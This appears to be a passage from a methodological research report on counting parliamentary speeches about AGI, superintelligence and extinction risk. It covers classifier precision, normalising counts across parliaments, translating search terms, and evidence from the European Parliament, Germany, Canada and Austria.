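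One finding does apply to AGI. Party families differ little in how often they discuss AI and work, but disagree sharply about it. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, roughly nine in ten from the radical left describe a threat, compared with about a third from conservatives, liberals and the radical right. A count of mentions would miss almost all of this disagreement, as it would the one in Congress over whether to ban superintelligence or build it first.

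### Why extinction is harder to classify than work

A classifier that works well on a common subject can do badly on a rare one, even if it makes mistakes at the same rate. Let $\pi$ be the share of speeches that are truly about the subject, $s$ the share of those that the classifier finds, and $f$ the share of the others that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

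Suppose, using invented percentages, that 2 percent of the 19,411 AI speeches concern extinction, and that the classifier finds 96 percent of these and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag about 373 speeches and wrongly flag about 571, so its precision would be only about 40 percent. The table applies the same error rates to a subject as common as work and to one rarer than extinction is in this example.

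| Share of AI speeches on the subject | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 percent (about the share for work) | 5,031 | 425 | 92% |
| 2 percent | 373 | 571 | 40% |
| 0.5 percent | 93 | 579 | 14% |

A false-flag rate of 3 percent may be too high. In the main test, the model wrongly flagged 5 of about 375 speeches, or 1.3 percent, and using that rate would raise precision in the middle row to about 60 percent. But with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, and the rate for speeches about work may not apply to speeches about extinction.

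Such errors also distort trends and comparisons. If the true share of extinction speeches doubled from 1 to 2 percent, the flagged share would rise only from 3.9 to 4.9 percent. A parliament where nobody had mentioned extinction would still have 3 percent of its AI speeches flagged.

Two passages from committee transcripts of the Senate of Canada show how such mistakes could arise. In April 2026, a speaker said that AI poses "an existential threat to cybersecurity". Another transcript contains a warning about the "longer-term existential threat" from digital beings more intelligent than people. A rule that requires an AI word near "existential threat" would keep both passages. To exclude the first, the coding instructions would have to require that the threat be to humanity.

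The simplest remedy is to read everything the classifier flags. At two minutes each, the 944 speeches would take about 31 hours to read, plus the cost of translation. This would remove the 571 speeches flagged by mistake and keep 373 of the 388 that are about extinction.

A cheaper option is to have a different model check the flagged speeches under a stricter rule, such as requiring a sentence that says AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. If it kept 95 percent of the correct flags and 10 percent of the wrong ones (again, invented figures), about 354 correct and 57 wrong flags would remain, a precision of 86 percent. Running the first model again would probably help less, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

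Neither remedy measures how many extinction speeches the classifier missed. A random sample of 538 AI speeches would contain only about 11 on extinction. Even if the classifier found all 11, the researcher could be 95 percent confident only that its recall was above 76 percent. It would be better to oversample likely extinction speeches, for example by combining several hundred that contain words such as "extinction" or "superintelligence" with a random sample of the rest. The researcher must then weight each group by its true size so that the results represent the parliaments.

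### Raw counts and rates

In Chueri and Törnberg's data, Taiwan and Singapore have the highest share of speeches about AI and work. Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy lean more towards describing a threat, while the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany lean strongly towards opportunity. Chueri and Törnberg advise caution about national rankings. Their comparison includes countries with as few as 25 speeches that give a clear diagnosis, and if 15 of those 25 describe a threat, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 79 percent. Comparing countries on mentions of extinction would be less reliable still, because even 388 speeches across 33 parliaments would average 12 per country over more than three years.

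Parliaments also differ in how long they sit and how they allocate speaking time. In the invented example below, country A has many short exchanges and country B has fewer, longer speeches.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting days in the year | 200 | 60 |
| Speech turns | 40,000 | 6,000 |
| Average words per turn | 100 | 600 |
| Turns that mention superintelligence | 60 | 24 |
| Such turns per sitting day | 0.30 | 0.40 |
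| Mention rate | 0.15% | 0.40% |
| Such turns per million words | 15 | 6.7 |

Country A has the most mentions in total and per million words, but country B has the highest mention rate per speech. The raw count favours parliaments that sit a lot, while the mention rate favours those with long speeches, because a long speech has more chances to include any given word. A ranking is convincing only if it holds both per speech and per million words.

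Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the AI Index's raw totals as evidence of a dramatic growth in parliamentary attention. He is probably right about the direction, since sitting time can't have grown nearly as much as the total. Comparing totals between countries is much riskier. He also cites a list of parliaments' actions on AI, which covered 50 countries by August 2025 and is compiled by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments. The list records bills, inquiries and seminars, so it doesn't depend on how much members speak, but a seminar on cybercrime counts as one action, the same as a major law.

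Changes within a country are usually safer to compare than levels. If a country's record captures only half of what members say about superintelligence, and this doesn't change, a doubling in the speeches will still appear as a doubling in the record. Chueri and Törnberg use a similar idea to compare parties:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \alpha + \delta_{\text{year}} + \gamma_{\text{family}} + u_{\text{country}} + v_{\text{party}}$$

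Here $p$ is the probability that a speech has some feature, such as describing a threat, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The model has terms for the year, the party family, the individual party and the country. The country term, $u_{\text{country}}$, captures whatever raises or lowers that probability throughout a parliament, including its transcription habits, so the study's conclusions about party families are much more reliable than its ranking of countries.

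### Different kinds of record

Editors change some full transcripts more than others, and some bodies publish only a summary. If a member says that superintelligence could kill everyone and the minutes record that she "raised concerns about advanced AI", neither a keyword search nor a model that reads the minutes can detect that she was talking about extinction.

Publication dates vary too. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Verbatim report of proceedings of 11 September 2025* (2026) came out on 4 June 2026, almost nine months after the sitting. *Plenarprotokoll 21/34* (2025), from Germany's lower house, the Bundestag, has a footnote giving 21 October 2025 as the date for the complete and final version. Records downloaded on the same day may therefore be final for one parliament, provisional for another and not yet published for a third. It is best to end the series at a date for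 which every parliament has published its final version.

Including committee records may affect counts of AGI and extinction mentions more than counts for other topics. On 1 December 2025, for example, the Canadian Commons committee on privacy and ethics heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Leahy also advises ControlAI, which Alfour helped to found. They asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk and to negotiate an international ban.

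In the transcript of the House of Commons of Canada's *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2025), the two witnesses used words beginning with "superintelligen" 21 times before any member asked a question. Twenty-five minutes into the meeting (11:25), the witnesses had used them 27 times and members four times. All four uses were by one MP, Mr Hardy, who asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped while other countries continued. Only the witnesses had said "extinction", eight times in total. Another MP, Ms Lapointe, soon told them she found their comments "very disturbing", but she had not used either word.

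Chueri and Törnberg's collection covers only plenary debates, so it leaves out this meeting. Adding committees for Canada alone would make Canada look more worried than countries whose committees meet in private. Including witnesses would exaggerate the difference further. A fair comparison needs plenary debates from every country, with separate counts for committee members and witnesses wherever committee transcripts exist.

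### Translating the search terms

Many languages have no single agreed term for AGI. Bitkom's *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026), a paper by a German digital industry association, uses "Allgemeine Künstliche Intelligenz", while the Science Media Center's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the transcript of a German press briefing, uses "generelle künstliche Intelligenz". German adjectives also change their endings, so an exact search for "Allgemeine Künstliche Intelligenz" misses "Allgemeinen Künstlichen Intelligenz" in Bitkom's opening sentence.

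"Superintelligence" translates easily into German as "Superintelligenz", but "loss of control" is harder because its usual translation, "Kontrollverlust", is also common in arguments about migration, which Germany's parliament debates far more often than rogue AI. The same English list of search terms can therefore have high precision when translated into one language and very low precision when translated into another.

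AGI can also be confused with "general-purpose AI", the legal term in the EU's AI Act for models that can do many different tasks. These models are already on the market, and the term doesn't imply that they match people at most things. In Japanese, the usual terms for both contain the same word, *hanyō*, so a translator or a language model could easily turn a speech about product rules into one about AGI.

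Canada is a good place to test a translated list because it publishes its debates in English and French. Hardy asked his questions in French, and the English translation contains "artificial superintelligence". A researcher could run the English list on the English version and the French list on the French version. Equivalent lists should select the same speeches, and any differences would show which terms need revising. Most countries have no such parallel text, so native speakers should write each list and test it on real debates.

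### The European Parliament and the Bundestag

*When Politicians Talk AI*, by Suter and colleagues, compares debates about AI in the European Parliament and the legislatures of the US, Singapore and Switzerland from 2014 to 2024. According to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), Suter and colleagues used BERTopic, a program that groups similar texts and lists each group's typical words, and two people then sorted the groups into themes. They found that the EU focused on ethical governance, the US on defence, and Singapore on innovation and the workforce. Swiss debates were fewer and mostly about regulation. These findings concern AI as a whole, and the published summary gives no count for AGI or extinction.

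Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the stories about AI in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that they hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was published by CAIS, a German internet research centre that shares its initials with the Center for AI Safety. The finding is compatible with the steep rise that Suter and colleagues found, because members could have told the same stories more often. But it suggests that a jump in mentions is poor evidence of a change of mind.

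Goldmann, in *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, compared 18 documents from the European Parliament with 25 from the Bundestag and coded about 1,400 narratives by hand. The most common type in both parliaments was "stories of control", which present a problem as manageable through policy. This is almost the opposite of a warning about loss of control. The second most common type was optimistic in the European Parliament ("stories of rising") and pessimistic in the Bundestag ("stories of decline"). Goldmann calls these findings preliminary. They suggest that extinction was not the dominant story in either parliament, though a few dramatic speeches could easily go unnoticed among 1,400 narratives.

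In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) studied hearings of the European Parliament's special committee on AI for views on bias and discrimination, so her study can't show how often members mentioned extinction.

Direct evidence of AGI and extinction language in the European Parliament is scattered. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the Parliament. She is not a member of the Parliament, so a count of members' views should exclude her.

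Some of the clearest language appears outside the debates. In June 2026, the *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026) asked the Parliament's leaders to set up a permanent committee on AI and robotics. It mentions the potential development of AGI and "eventually artificial superintelligence", mainly when describing a contest in which Europe is falling behind. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes talks on existential risk that the campaign group gave to members in February 2026. The talks seem to have been given at an event rather than a sitting, and PauseAI has an interest in showing that members agreed with it.

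A European Parliament committee debated the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's Mythos model on 6 May 2026. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that members asked about misuse of the model and gaps in the rules. A coder should not label this debate as talk of extinction just because Mythos is one of the most capable models. The debate would belong in a broader count of concern about advanced AI, but a list of search terms limited to AGI could miss it.

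### Canada, Austria and the parliaments still to count

Canadian legislators have also taken positions on superintelligence outside the parliamentary record. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for an international regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence, lists Judy Sgro, Joël Godin and Senator Kim Pate among its supporters. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, most of whom may never have said "superintelligence" in a debate. A count of speeches would therefore understate the support, and a count of signatories would depend on whether Champoux is counted as one person or as all of his party's MPs.

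Parliaments' research papers can show that the subject reached them long before members debated it much. A foresight paper for the Austrian Parliament (2018) discussed existential risks from AI more than four years before ChatGPT was released. It was updated in November 2022, the month of the release. The paper shows that the parliament had information about the risk, but members may not have read it or agreed with it.

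For Australia and most of Asia, the best place to start is probably Chueri and Törnberg's collection, which includes Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and Taiwan. The researchers plan to release their data and code when the paper is published. Someone could then recode the 19,411 AI speeches and read every one flagged for AGI, extinction or loss of control. The present coding can't be used to identify those speeches. For instance, one of the paper's examples of support for restriction is a 2026 Australian Labor speech about risks to employment or creative work.
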